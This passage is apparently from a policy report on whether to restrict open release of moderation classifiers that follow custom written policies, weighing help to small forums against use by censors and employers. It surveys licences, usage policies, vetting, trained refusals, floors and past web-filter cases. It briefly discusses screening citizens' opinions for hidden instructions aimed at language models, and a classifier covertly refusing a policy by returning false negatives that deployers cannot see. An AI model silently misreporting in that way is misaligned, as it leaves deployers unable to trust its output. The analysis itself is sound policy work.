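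Developers are working to close that gap. To make training data for YuFeng-XGuard, its developers took harmless texts and had another model write rules that specifically banned them. A shop that bans a legal product also needs a classifier that can enforce rules against harmless text.

A dedicated classifier is easier to use than a general model, though it is hard to measure how much easier. With a general model, somebody has to find a prompt that works, make the output consistent and deal with refusals. GPT-5.5 refused more often than gpt-oss-safeguard in the SafePyramid test. A dedicated classifier comes with a fixed format and a guide to writing policies. This saves an engineer perhaps a few days, but it could determine whether an office without an engineer goes ahead with the project at all.

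### What withholding release would cost

Open release most clearly benefits people who run small platforms. Chakrabarti and colleagues considered the worry that more efficient moderation would entrench the values of large platforms. They expect a model without built-in values to help subreddits, Discord servers and Bluesky communities, which can't afford sophisticated moderation and would otherwise adopt the defaults of larger systems. But they admit that nobody can predict whether rules will become more varied, because that depends on who adopts the model. They also concede that greater efficiency and accuracy could make state censorship more effective.

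ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open safety tools, makes a similar case with fewer reservations. It argues in its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, that organisations should be able to set their own rules instead of adopting OpenAI's. It also welcomes the release as a permanent shared resource that "can never be withdrawn". This protects a small forum from a provider that raises its prices or changes its mind, but it also protects a ministry in the same way, which the announcement doesn't discuss. ROOST isn't neutral, since it worked on the release with OpenAI for months, but its point about imposed rules has independent support.

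Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, found that existing guard models made many mistakes on Taiwanese text, partly because of local political terms, slang and the mixing of Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. They point out that questions about same-sex marriage may deserve different labels in Taiwan and Singapore, although people speak Mandarin in both. Their own model cut the false alarm rate to roughly 0.2%, from roughly 3.9% for the strongest rival. They conclude that regional communities should base safety standards on their own language and context rather than accept boundaries that come from dominant languages.

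Getting there without a written policy took considerable work. At least two people labelled each of 2,939 items, and annotators checked about 2,600 prompts written by a language model and kept 633. A telecoms laboratory can do this, but a volunteer forum moderator cannot. If providers released only fixed-taxonomy classifiers, the volunteer would probably take whatever categories came with the best free model, which could well be a Chinese model with a category for political sensitivity.

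A provider could instead keep a policy-following classifier on its own servers and let small platforms use it there. The platforms could still write their own rules, but they would have to send their users' posts to another company, including any private messages they moderate. Some projects might find this hard to accept. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes researchers using gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard to check citizens' written opinions for hidden instructions meant to manipulate a language model. Participants in such a project might reasonably object if their political opinions went to a foreign company. They should also want to see the researchers' prompt, because a different prompt could screen out opinions based on their content.

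### Can anyone read the rules?

Supporters of policy-following classifiers also argue that they make moderation more transparent. A fixed-taxonomy classifier stores its boundary in millions or billions of numbers. Developers can publish the category names, but Chakrabarti and colleagues note that platforms often decide what to enforce using severity data they keep private. Users can read a written policy, a court can compare it with the law, and an employee who finds it alarming can leak it.

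Asking a model about its trained-in rules is an unreliable way to learn them. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compared the safety rules that four general models stated with how they behaved. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.80 for consistency between the two, but the DeepSeek and Llama models scored below 0.30. Even o4-mini failed to give a clear rule for 29% of the categories. These were chatbots, not moderation classifiers, but a classifier that can only output a label reveals even less about its boundary.

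A published policy is even more useful when the model is open-weight, because outsiders can run the same model with the same policy and check a disputed label. A leak can also let outsiders test a prompt, as the China Media Project could do in a chatbot with the one from the Baidu-linked server.

Nothing in the design of CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard requires the deployer to publish its policy, and a censor has obvious reasons not to. A government could also publish a narrow policy and enforce a broader one. Outsiders might detect this by posting test messages and comparing the deletions with the published rules, though they could not easily tell whether a deletion came from the policy, a human reviewer or an error.

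A model's stated reasons for its verdicts have the same limitation. ROOST describes gpt-oss-safeguard's explanations as transparency for the organisations using it, which do not include the people whose posts are removed. An explanation may also be misleading. Feng and colleagues caution that their model's written analysis is not a verified account of how it reached its verdict.

The transparency argument is therefore strongest where outside pressure, such as from a court, a regulator or angry users, can force the deployer to publish its policy. It is much weaker in the countries where censorship is worst, although even there a written policy can leak, which is mostly impossible for a boundary learned in training.

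### Classifiers that detect censorship

Researchers have also used classifiers to detect signs of censorship. Mohamed Ahmed and Jeffrey Knockel of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, helped design one that estimates whether a Chinese text resembles writing that has been through state censorship. Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (2025) describes the concern behind it, that language models trained on censored text will tend to produce answers that agree with the state.

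According to the model's download page, *CensorshipDetector*, by the user mohamedah, the researchers trained a small language model to distinguish articles in Chinese-language Wikipedia from 587,819 articles in Baidu Baike, the censored encyclopedia. It correctly classified 99.98% of the encyclopedia articles held back from training and 91% of 5,039 news articles. It labelled 93% of the articles from Chinese state media as censored, but also 13% of those from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

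The near-perfect score on encyclopedias is a little suspicious, because a model could get it by learning each site's house style. The news test is better evidence, but state newspapers and the *New York Times* also differ in many ways besides censorship. The detector is probably more useful for comparing large collections of text, such as the answers of two chatbots, than for deciding whether somebody censored a particular article.

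*Refusal Steering* (2025) uses a general language model to judge whether a chatbot is avoiding a political question. Chinese chatbots often do this without refusing, by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating an official narrative. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" misses these evasions, but a language model can recognise them.

Neither project needed a policy-following classifier. Citizen Lab's detector is closer to a fixed-taxonomy classifier, and the judge is a general model with a prompt. If withholding a classifier would barely slow a well-equipped censor, because it could use a substitute, then it would barely slow these researchers either.

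### Who gains most?

China gains very little from foreign releases. By September 2026, Alibaba, Ant Group and the National University of Defense Technology had all developed models that take custom rules, and any ministry could prompt DeepSeek or Qwen. Foreign releases may have saved Chinese developers some time. For example, YuFeng-XGuard's training data includes answers written by GPT-OSS, the general model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard. But its developers also used Qwen and DeepSeek to write answers, so the help was probably minor.

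A poorer state without an AI industry has more to gain in principle, but a classifier is useless without posts to classify. If most of the population uses Facebook or WhatsApp, the government can only collect public posts, because it can't put its own filter inside those services. Language is also an obstacle, since CoPE's developers tested it only in English. Qwen3Guard nominally supports 119 languages and dialects, but about 94% of its training data is in thirteen of them, which do not include Amharic or Burmese. Ethiopia and Myanmar, where those languages are widely spoken, obtained finished network equipment from Geedge. This suggests that such governments prefer to buy a working system. If so, a free classifier helps the contractor more than the state. No public evidence shows a poorer state running a policy-following classifier on citizens' posts.

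Whether these classifiers give a local authority something new depends on the country. A Chinese county can already choose among several commercial services, and the provincial teams in OpenAI's report apparently experimented with domestic general models. A town hall elsewhere may have no censorship vendors to buy from and no engineer to write prompts. A small classifier with clear instructions could give such an office a capability it lacked, though again there is no known case.

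*TWGuard* is direct evidence that engineers at a telecoms company can adapt a moderation classifier themselves. Chu and colleagues, who work at the laboratories of the Taiwanese operator Chunghwa Telecom, trained their model on one workstation with a single graphics card and chose a size that would run on cheaper cards. They aimed to protect chatbot users, but an operator under government pressure could use the same method to filter unencrypted text messages. Such a company doesn't need a policy-following classifier, but it does benefit from open release, because Chu and colleagues started from Llama Guard 3, a fixed-taxonomy classifier that Meta had given away.

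Employers may gain the most relative to what they had before. An employer already has its staff's chat messages, but it probably has nobody who can train a model. Few vendors would advertise a filter for talk of unions. The employer could send the messages to a hosted general model, but the provider might notice and close the account. Running an open-weight classifier on an office computer removes that risk. There is little evidence that employers want this, though Tencent sells a tool for checking workplace messages and Amazon considered a list of banned words.

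The employer is also in nearly the same position as the small forum. Both already have the text, lack the staff to train a classifier, and want to enforce a rule that no provider has put on its list. Withholding the model would therefore hinder both far more than it would hinder China.

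## What forms could a floor or ceiling take, and would it hold?

A provider that releases a policy-following classifier can try to restrict how deployers use it. It can write limits into a licence or usage policy, vet its customers, check the policies they submit, train the model to refuse some of those policies, or require deployers to state a purpose. These measures are easiest to design against rules that are repressive whoever applies them, but whether a rule is repressive often depends on who applies it.

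### One rule, three deployers

Suppose three deployers write the same policy: "Flag posts about national politics." One runs a gardening forum, another is an employer with a staff chat, and the third is a telecoms regulator that filters every public post in the country. Each receives a post complaining that the government's new water tax will ruin allotments everywhere. A good classifier flags the post in all three cases.

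The rule is reasonable on the gardening forum, where politics is off topic and members can argue about the tax elsewhere. It is doubtful in the employer's chat. An employer may want to keep election quarrels out of working hours, but the rule also lets managers see who has been discussing a minimum-wage bill. The rule is repressive when the regulator applies it, because people have nowhere else to post the complaint. It also fails the three-part test, since no threat makes it necessary to hide all political speech.

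To tell these cases apart, a provider would have to know who the deployer is, where else the speakers can go, and what happens to a flagged post. The policy contains none of this information. OpenAI leaves the last point to developers, who decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. Even knowing who the deployer is may not be enough, since a regulator could sensibly apply the same rule to a comments page about broadband speeds.

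A provider could instead allow bans on a subject and reject bans on a viewpoint. "No politics" would pass, and "no criticism of the president" would not. That would stop some crude policies while still letting a gardening forum ban politics. But it would also prevent a political party's supporters from keeping attacks on its leader off their own message board, which is a reasonable policy. And a censor could still suppress a great deal with neutral wording, like that of the prompt on the Baidu-linked server.

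### Licence terms

A licence sets the conditions for using a model. The provider enforces them by suing or withdrawing permission, so it must first find out that someone has broken them. CoPE's licence terms have changed considerably since its first release.

In December 2024, the download page for Zentropi's *CoPE-A* (2024) required people to share their contact details and listed surveillance under "prohibited uses". A year later, Chakrabarti and colleagues recommended a version of OpenRAIL, a family of licences that let people share and adapt a model but restrict how they use it. Their proposed terms would prohibit mass surveillance, with definitions taken from the guidance of a UN special rapporteur. Anyone who passed the model on would have to keep the restrictions, and the licensor could restrict or update the model after detecting a violation. They admit that such terms are hard to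 enforce. They expect the terms to create more accountability "in places where rule of law is respected", but the worst censorship mostly happens elsewhere.

The paper describes the first CoPE model as an OpenRAIL release, but the model's successor has much looser terms. According to Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, last updated in May 2026, the new text-only model is licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits almost any use. Surveillance is now only "discouraged". The company chose Apache because it believes all AI-powered platforms should have access to such tools, and it still invites researchers to help it reduce the risk of misuse.

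Zentropi has kept more control over the version that can classify images and video, *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*. Using it requires a commercial licence, and Zentropi asks applicants for their contact details and intended use. The company could use the answers to screen out censors, but it says it collects them to route requests. Since it also sells subscriptions, the form may well be mainly for its sales staff.

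Even the licence that Chakrabarti and colleagues proposed has a gap, because its restrictions concern surveillance and privacy, not censorship. A ministry that hides posts without recording who wrote them could argue that it isn't conducting surveillance.

OpenAI's open-weight classifier has never had a comparable restriction. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) places it under Apache 2.0 and the usage policy for OpenAI's general gpt-oss models. That document, *USAGE POLICY*, is two sentences long. The first expresses the hope that people will use the tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically". The second imposes the only duty, to "comply with all applicable law", which does not constrain a government that writes the law. If a country makes it a crime to insult the president, a platform that uses the classifier to delete insults is doing what the usage policy requires.

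Meta's terms are stricter overall but no more specific about censorship. Meta released Llama Guard 3, the fixed-taxonomy classifier that the Taiwanese engineers adapted, in 2024 under the Llama 3.1 licence. The licence's acceptable-use policy forbids espionage and processing sensitive personal information without legally required consent, but it has no rule against suppressing speech. Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model, but Meta cannot check whether a ministry has done so.

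### Usage policies for hosted models

Customers of a hosted model agree to a usage policy, which the provider can enforce without going to court. The most direct rule on censorship is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which bars customers from using its Claude models to "identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". The same section permits content moderation unless it serves a prohibited purpose. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026 in its *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

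The rule depends on whom the censorship is for, so it sensibly allows the gardening forum to flag national politics and forbids the regulator to do the same. It doesn't cover the employer, which is not a government. A related rule against tracking people's communications without their consent might cover the employer, though an employer could write that consent into its contracts.

The words "on behalf of" are less clear when a private platform acts under a legal order. If a platform deletes insults to the president to avoid a fine, this could be described as moderation, obedience to the law or censorship for the state. Anthropic doesn't define "censor" in the rule, so it is also unclear whether a police force could use Claude to find death threats for removal. The ban isn't absolute, because Anthropic may agree different restrictions with a government customer if it judges that the contract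 and safeguards adequately address the potential harms.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention censorship. The nearest rule forbids using the company's services to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights". It could cover more than Anthropic's rule because it isn't limited to governments, but it is much vaguer. An employer that flags political talk could reply that Article 19 binds only states, so it has not interfered with anyone's rights.

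OpenAI has separate principles for its work with national security and police agencies, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, including using its tools to retaliate against people "for the lawful exercise of rights". The word "lawful" weakens the promise wherever criticism of the government is a crime. The definition of "domestic" also covers only a government's own population and others within its jurisdiction, so it would probably exclude the Qianyue tool, whose promoters boasted of watching protesters abroad. OpenAI's general policies would still forbid that work, because intelligence agencies need the company's approval.

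Cloud companies sell filters that raise the same problem. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, for example, lets a customer describe a "denied topic" in ordinary language, and that topic can be national politics as easily as investment advice.

| Model or service | Terms | Most relevant restriction |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A | OpenRAIL licence | Model page prohibits surveillance |
| CoPE-B, text only | Apache 2.0 | Model page discourages surveillance |
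| CoPE-B, text and images | Commercial licence | Applicants must state an intended use |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | Users must obey applicable law |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta's Llama 3.1 licence | No espionage or unlawful use of sensitive personal data |
| Anthropic's hosted models | Usage policy | No identifying content to censor for a government |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Usage policies | No interference with human rights; security agencies need approval |

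Among these terms, only Anthropic's policy explicitly mentions censorship, and it covers hosted general-purpose models that can follow a moderation policy. The specialised classifiers that anyone can download have the weakest restrictions.

### Vetting customers

The three deployers differ in who they are, so it makes sense for a provider to investigate the customer rather than the policy. OpenAI now does this for some customers, requiring advance approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence users, and for any intermediary that gives third parties direct access to its models. Without the second requirement, a reseller could hide the real user. A telecoms regulator might still escape review by saying it does no national security, law enforcement or intelligence work.

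When choosing government partners, OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies. It also considers democratic governance, respect for human rights, and how well outside bodies can oversee the agency. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and that strategic alignment may count in their favour but should not decide the question by itself. It expects its decisions to build up into something like case law. It promises to share these precedents within the company, which would not let outsiders see why it had approved a particular ministry.

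OpenAI once tried to vet far more of its customers. According to the changelog of its usage policies, it had a review process for applications in early 2022. By October of that year, developers no longer had to wait for approval, and in November the company stopped requiring them to register their applications. It switched to monitoring for violations with automated and manual methods. OpenAI gave no reason in the changelog, but reviewing every application would probably have become unmanageable as the number of customers grew.

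Vetting fails when the customer is a front for someone else. A ministry can buy through a contractor, and many companies in China's opinion-monitoring industry serve both governments and ordinary businesses. A contractor also has staff who know how to fill in a provider's form. The volunteer who moderates the gardening forum may have no registered company and may give up on the paperwork, so a strict process could exclude the people these classifiers help most.

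Anthropic's verification programmes offer a possible model for a compromise. The company applies real-time safeguards to certain cybersecurity and life-science work, and people with a legitimate need can apply for looser ones. Similarly, a provider could by default block policies that forbid political criticism, then lift the block for a party's message board after checking who runs the board. The gardening forum would never need to apply, because its policy forbids a whole subject rather than a particular viewpoint. None of the terms in the table sets up such a scheme for moderation policies.

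Governments can also punish a provider for its limits. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept its limits despite the designation, but a smaller company that depended on government contracts might well give in, and its customers might not hear about it.

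### Checking the policies that deployers submit

On a hosted service, a second model could read every policy before the classifier applies it, and reject those that forbid, for example, accusations of corruption against officials. This check would run automatically, and the provider would not need to know anything about the customer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes such a check. The closest measures are Anthropic's real-time safeguards, which can block certain outputs, and the "misuse classifiers" that OpenAI mentions as an option for high-risk government work.

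The check would catch openly repressive policies, but it can't distinguish a censor from a harmless customer who submits the same text. Suppose that 10,000 customers submit an identical ban on national politics, and 20 of them are state bodies filtering the public's posts. Rejecting the policy would turn away 9,980 harmless customers along with the 20 censors, while accepting it would let all 20 through. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the texts are the same. A censor whose policy is rejected can also resubmit it in more neutral language.

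The provider of a hosted model has better evidence in the posts it receives. The gardening forum sends a few hundred a day, mostly about plants, while the regulator sends millions about everything. The provider could tell these two customers apart within an hour by the volume and variety of their posts. It would have more trouble identifying the employer, whose traffic looks like any other workplace's. It would also have to inspect the messages of people who never agreed to deal with it, in order to protect them from inspection by someone else.

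### Training the model to refuse

A provider could also train the classifier to reject certain policies. This ceiling would apply wherever the model ran, even without staff monitoring it.

Training a model to refuse repressive policies conflicts with training like CoPE's, which deliberately avoids teaching any consistent set of values. A model can't refuse a repressive policy without some standard of what is repressive. Its developers would have to teach it to ignore its own standards for nearly every policy and apply them to a few, and it would have to identify those few from text that often doesn't show whether a policy is repressive.

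Mistaken refusals could be hard to notice, since CoPE can refuse only by returning a false 0. Consider a policy against posts that accuse election workers of fraud and give their home addresses. A model that misclassified the policy as a ban on political criticism would let the addresses through, and the deployer would assume that nobody had posted any. gpt-oss-safeguard also returns its reasoning, so a deployer could discover the refusal by reading it.

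Refusals by a hosted model have a limited effect even when they work as intended. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that ChatGPT refused to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister for the user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

### Asking for a purpose

A deployer could also be required to explain why it wants a rule. The best example is *Moderator* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a system that lets an administrator specify which pictures an image generator should no longer produce, then alters the model to make those pictures much harder to generate. Moderator tries to prevent content from being made, whereas a classifier labels content that already exists, but administrators write similar policies for both.

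Each policy names a method (remove, replace or blur), the objects, actions or styles it applies to, and a purpose after the word "BECAUSE". One example policy targets fake pictures of Donald Trump fighting with police. It replaces "fighting with police" with "standing with police", and its stated purpose is "political propaganda". Wang and colleagues added the purpose field because moderation is controversial and they wanted the motive to be explicit.

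The purpose field is free text, and the software doesn't judge whether the purpose is true or good. The other parts of the policy determine how the model changes. Wang and colleagues use "..." as the purpose in some of their examples. They tested the system with 14 people playing administrators, who needed an average of 2.29 attempts to write a policy that worked. Every task came with a suitable reason, such as copyright or self-harm, so the study can't show what happens when an administrator has a bad one.

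A censor might not need to lie about its purpose. Wang and colleagues drew up a list of 24 purposes from the rules of social media platforms and the laws of several countries. The list includes preventing bloody images and fraud, but also "National unity and sovereignty", "Insulting beliefs" and "Falsified history". They point out that China treats content threatening national unity as illegal, while the United States and the United Kingdom have no similar rule. An official could honestly choose national unity as the purpose and still fail the three-part test.

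Wang and colleagues warn that people could use Moderator for censorship. They recommend transparent policies, oversight and the inclusion of diverse perspectives, and call the purpose field only "an initial step". However, they assume in their security analysis that the administrator is trustworthy and that the user might misbehave, as when a parent restricts the images a child's phone can generate. That assumption is fine for a family, but it leaves out the case in which the administrator uses Moderator to censor.

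A stated purpose is more useful when somebody can compare it with the facts. If a hosted customer claims to run a gardening forum and then sends posts from an entire country, the provider can close the account for lying, without deciding whether the policy is repressive. If the deployer has to publish its purpose, the people whose posts it removes can make the comparison themselves. When a ministry runs an open-weight model privately, nobody outside the ministry can check the purpose it writes in the prompt.

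### Why ceilings hold better on hosted models

All of these measures depend on someone being able to find out what a deployer is doing and stop it. The provider of a hosted model has the policy, the posts and the payment details, and it can close the account. It can also correct a ceiling that is too weak or too strict for every customer at once.

The provider of an open-weight model can do little to monitor or control its use. The download page for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard model lists 5,595 downloads in a month, but doesn't show what anyone did with the model. A deployer that has the files can modify the model, including any refusals the provider trained into it, and the provider can't replace copies already in use. ROOST welcomed the fact that nobody can withdraw the model, but this also means that nobody could withdraw a copy with a badly designed ceiling, or with none.

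OpenAI didn't intend gpt-oss-safeguard to serve as a chatbot, but tested its safety in that role because people could use an open model that way regardless. A provider that applied the same reasoning to moderation would assume that some deployers will write repressive policies, whatever its model card recommends.

Releasing a hosted model as a download also undermines the ceiling on the hosted version. Zentropi offers its text-only classifier through its own servers and as a free download that runs on a single high-end chip. If the company closed a ministry's account, the ministry could download the model and keep using it. It would need an engineer and some hardware, which might stop a town hall but not a national regulator.

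Hosting doesn't guarantee oversight either. OpenAI accepts in its principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive government settings. A misused classifier could do the most harm in those settings, so the company proposes that government oversight officials monitor them with tools such as audit logs. That works only in countries where those officials are independent of the agency they oversee.

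A ceiling trained into an open-weight model may still be useful. The small offices that gain most from a classifier with clear instructions are probably also the least able to modify a model. A ceiling would slow them down, though they could switch to a general model.

### Floors

A floor is hard to enforce because the classifier only flags posts, and a deployer who wanted to keep posts that sexualise children could ignore the flags. On an open-weight model, a floor therefore mainly helps deployers who forgot to write a rule, and an optional rule would help most of them just as well. OpenAI has published optional policies that developers can adapt for services teenagers use. They cover six subjects, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges.

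A hosted provider can report content as well as flag it. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material that it detects to the authorities, and defines a child as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction". OpenAI reports such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. Customers cannot turn these rules off by writing a different policy.

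Child sexual abuse material is the easy case for a floor. Nearly every country forbids it, its production harms an identifiable child, and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to publish it. Article 19 allows restrictions that protect the rights of others, so a narrow ban easily passes the three-part test. But the case is clearest for images, which neither gpt-oss-safeguard nor the text-only CoPE can process. A floor in either model would have to classify text, and a survivor's account of abuse, a court report and a worried parent's question to a doctor can all resemble the material it is meant to detect.

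Extremism is much harder, because people disagree about what it is. Anthropic forbids using its models to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", but the rule doesn't define extremism. Governments regularly call their opponents extremists or terrorists. A provider that built a floor from official lists would enforce those governments' decisions on every deployer, including the forums where the opponents' supporters talk. If the provider wrote its own definition, its mistakes would spread to every platform that used the model. When ROOST welcomed the new CoPE model, it praised the way teams "stay in charge of what counts as harmful". An extremism floor would take that decision away from them on one of the most contested subjects in moderation.

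Zentropi's tests give some idea of how often a built-in definition could flag the wrong posts. The company asked various models to apply its policy on violence, and one of them, Llama Guard 4, has its own fixed categories.

| Model | Kind | Precision, violence | Recall, violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B, text only | Policy-following | 70% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Policy-following | 51% | 56% |
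| Llama Guard 4 | Fixed-taxonomy | 27% | 79% |

Llama Guard 4 caught as many violations as CoPE-B, but nearly three-quarters of the posts it flagged were allowed under the policy. ShieldGemma, which also has built-in categories, missed about 95% of the violations. Zentropi concludes that classifiers with built-in categories tend to flag too much or miss what the policy describes. Zentropi wrote the test and sells a rival product, so it may overstate the gap between these classifiers and CoPE-B. Still, a floor adds a built-in definition to a policy-following model, so it would probably bring back some of these errors.

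Exceptions usually keep a broad ban from doing this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues cite Facebook's rule against images of uncovered female nipples, which makes exceptions for breastfeeding, birth, health and protest. Another Facebook rule forbids pictures of dead bodies with visible internal organs, except in a medical setting. Moderator's first policy format had an "unless" clause for exceptions, but Wang and colleagues removed it because policies that both allowed and forbade content easily came into conflict. Administrators had to narrow the ban itself instead.

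A floor that flagged nudity without Facebook's exceptions would flag a breastfeeding support group's photographs, and an extremism floor without an exception for evidence would flag a war crimes archive. The group or the archive could normally fix such an error by adding a sentence to its policy, but that wouldn't work here because a floor applies regardless of the policy.

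## Did earlier limits on filtering tools work?

Companies that sold web filters had to decide what to do about censors long before language models could apply a written policy. According to the OpenNet Initiative's *Middle East Censors Use Western Technologies to Block Viruses and Free Speech*, a commercial filter combines software that blocks requests for certain sites with a list, kept by the supplier, that sorts millions of web addresses into categories. The buyer picks which categories to block and can also create its own category containing any addresses it likes. The supplier's categories work much like a fixed-taxonomy classifier, and the buyer's own category is a very crude version of a written policy.

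Schools, offices and governments used the same filters. In *West Censoring East*, a study for the OpenNet Initiative, Noman and York (2011) found national censors using Western-built filters in nine Middle Eastern and North African countries, which together had more than 20 million internet users. The study's foreword cites a 1997 warning by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig about "vertical portability", meaning that a state can censor everybody with the same tool parents use on one computer.

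### Websense stops the updates

Websense, an American company, had an unusually clear rule, which the OpenNet Initiative's *Websense Bars Yemen's Government from Further Software Updates* reproduces. Websense would not sell to governments or internet providers engaged in government-imposed censorship, and would withdraw its technology if it discovered such censorship after a sale. It made an exception for keeping pornography from minors. For example, a national provider could block adult sites for everyone, as long as adults could regain access by proving their age.

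In 2009 the OpenNet Initiative reported that both of Yemen's government-run internet providers were using Websense. This was easy to discover because the page one provider showed users when it blocked a site still named Websense. The filters blocked sex education and privacy tools as well as pornography. They also blocked the site of the Yemeni Socialist Party, which was probably not on Websense's own list, according to Slashdot's *Yemenis Should Be Incensed At Websense*. The provider had presumably added it by hand.

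Websense had reason to suspect a problem as early as 2001, when it named TeleYemen, one of the two providers, among its major new accounts. But it acted only after outsiders asked about Yemen. In August 2009 it announced that it had identified the subscriptions involved and stopped their downloads of the list. It could therefore tell which subscriptions were being used to download updates, but nothing in its statement suggests that it could see what a customer had added to the list.

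Stopping updates was also a fairly weak penalty. As the Slashdot essay pointed out at the time, Websense couldn't make anyone uninstall the software. Every site on the old list or added by the provider would stay blocked. Only new sites would get through, so the filter would gradually get worse. The essay said Yemen might keep using the frozen list, buy a new subscription through a shell company, or switch to SmartFilter, a rival American product.

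The cut-off may also have been incomplete. In August 2010 the OpenNet Initiative found its own website blocked in Yemen, wrongly, as a tool for evading filters. Websense's database contained the same mistake. About ten days after the researchers confirmed the block, Websense reclassified the site as an educational institution, and it soon became accessible in Yemen. A list frozen a year earlier could not have received that correction. Noman and York infer that updates were still arriving but say they cannot establish it, and an official in Yemen could also have unblocked the site by hand. Another sign of continued updates is that Yemen blocked York's personal site shortly after York wrote a post in 2010 with "sex" in the title, and Websense had classified the site as a sex site.

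The Slashdot essay had proposed a better test, in which someone would set up a new site for evading filters, tell only Websense about it, and see whether it was blocked in Yemen. Websense could have settled the matter from its own records, but it declined to comment when a journalist asked in 2011, according to a press report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

By January 2011, seventeen months after Websense announced the cut-off, YemenNet, the larger provider, was using a filter from the Canadian company Netsweeper. It isn't known whether the loss of Websense's updates caused the change. Either way, people in Yemen gained little from Websense's policy, because a company without such a policy was ready to sell. At the time of the announcement, The Register (2009) credited Websense with taking a stand but already noted that this left the region's market open to SmartFilter.

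### Netsweeper drops a category

Netsweeper, by contrast, offered in its marketing to help customers meet government rules "based on social, religious or political ideals", and its sales director said in 2011 that filtering decisions are up to whoever chooses to filter.

*Planet Netsweeper* (Dalek, Gill and colleagues, 2018), a Citizen Lab study, measured where Netsweeper's products ended up. The researchers scanned every address on the internet for responses distinctive to Netsweeper's equipment, combined the results with tests that volunteers ran inside the countries, and found installations in 30 countries. Many of Netsweeper's customers are schools and private companies, so the researchers concentrated on ten countries where the filter appeared to be running on the networks of large public internet providers. These included Bahrain, Pakistan, Yemen and the United Arab Emirates.

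Netsweeper had a ready-made category called "Alternative Lifestyles", described as covering "non-traditional sexual practices, interests and orientations", including sites with no pornographic intent. Among the installations studied, Citizen Lab saw this category in use only at du, a provider in the Emirates. There it blocked the Human Rights Campaign, a large American gay rights organisation, a health centre for gay men, and an online magazine. It also blocked Caritas, a Catholic charity, apparently by mistake. In an open letter that July, Citizen Lab (2018) counted 25 instances of the category blocking the site of ILGA, an international federation of LGBTQ groups.

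Netsweeper said in reply to the study that it could not prevent a customer from "manually overriding its software". But as Dalek and colleagues pointed out, choosing a category from the supplier's menu is not an override, because the product is meant to be used that way.

Two rights groups, All Out and R3D, began a public campaign against Netsweeper's "Alternative Lifestyles" category on 13 December 2018. Vice's *Canadian Internet Filtering Company Says It's Stopped 'Alternative Lifestyles' Censorship* reports that the company's chief technology officer said the category no longer existed as of 25 December. All Out called this encouraging but wanted Citizen Lab to verify it. When Vice asked whether customers could still set up the filter to block LGBTQ content, the officer answered that Netsweeper "cannot control how a person uses the tool".

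Citizen Lab had found 548 blocked addresses in the Emirates, and the most common category, at 44%, was "Custom", the provider's own list. That list included Greenpeace and a Canadian site about same-sex marriage. An administrator who lost the "Alternative Lifestyles" category could copy its best-known sites into the custom list in an afternoon. Finding new sites would take continuing work, which Netsweeper had previously done for its customers.

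A later study leaves the effect of the removal uncertain. Citizen Lab's *No Access* (2021) found 51 blocked LGBTIQ web addresses in the Emirates, but its data run from June 2016 to July 2020, combining the periods before and after the removal. The researchers also detected a second filter there, WireFilter. Its maker is based in Riyadh, according to OONI, the network-measurement group that collected the data, so a Canadian campaign has little influence over it.

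Netsweeper could have cut off a customer the way Websense did, at least in Yemen. By 2015 the Houthis, an armed group whose leaders were under United Nations sanctions, controlled YemenNet. A Citizen Lab experiment that year confirmed that Netsweeper was still updating its installations in the country. The company responded in January 2016 by suing Citizen Lab's director and the University of Toronto for $3.5 million, but dropped the suit three months later. In December 2017 a Yemeni news site, Sahafa.net, publicly asked Netsweeper to end its service, but Dalek and colleagues still found its equipment in Yemen the following April.

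Canada's government could also have applied pressure, but it had instead helped to promote Netsweeper's exports. Vice reports that the government provided the company with hundreds of thousands of dollars in funding over the years.

### Washington lists Sandvine

Sandvine, another Canadian company, sells equipment that inspects the traffic passing through a network. Egypt's government used the equipment to censor news and human rights activists, according to an article in Law360. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department added Sandvine to its Entity List. Sandvine could then no longer receive American goods or technology without a special licence, which the department would probably have refused, according to *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*, a Reuters story published by CNBC Africa.

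This was much more serious for Sandvine than bad publicity, and the company changed its business within months. By October it had left 32 countries that the department considered undemocratic and was leaving 24 more. Egypt was among those it had decided to stop serving. Sandvine also promised to monitor misuse of its technology wherever it still did business. The department announced Sandvine's removal from the list on 21 October 2024, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removing Canadian Tech Firm From Entity List After Compliance Reforms* (2024) gives the effective date as two days later. A Commerce official called the case a clear example of how the list can influence companies.

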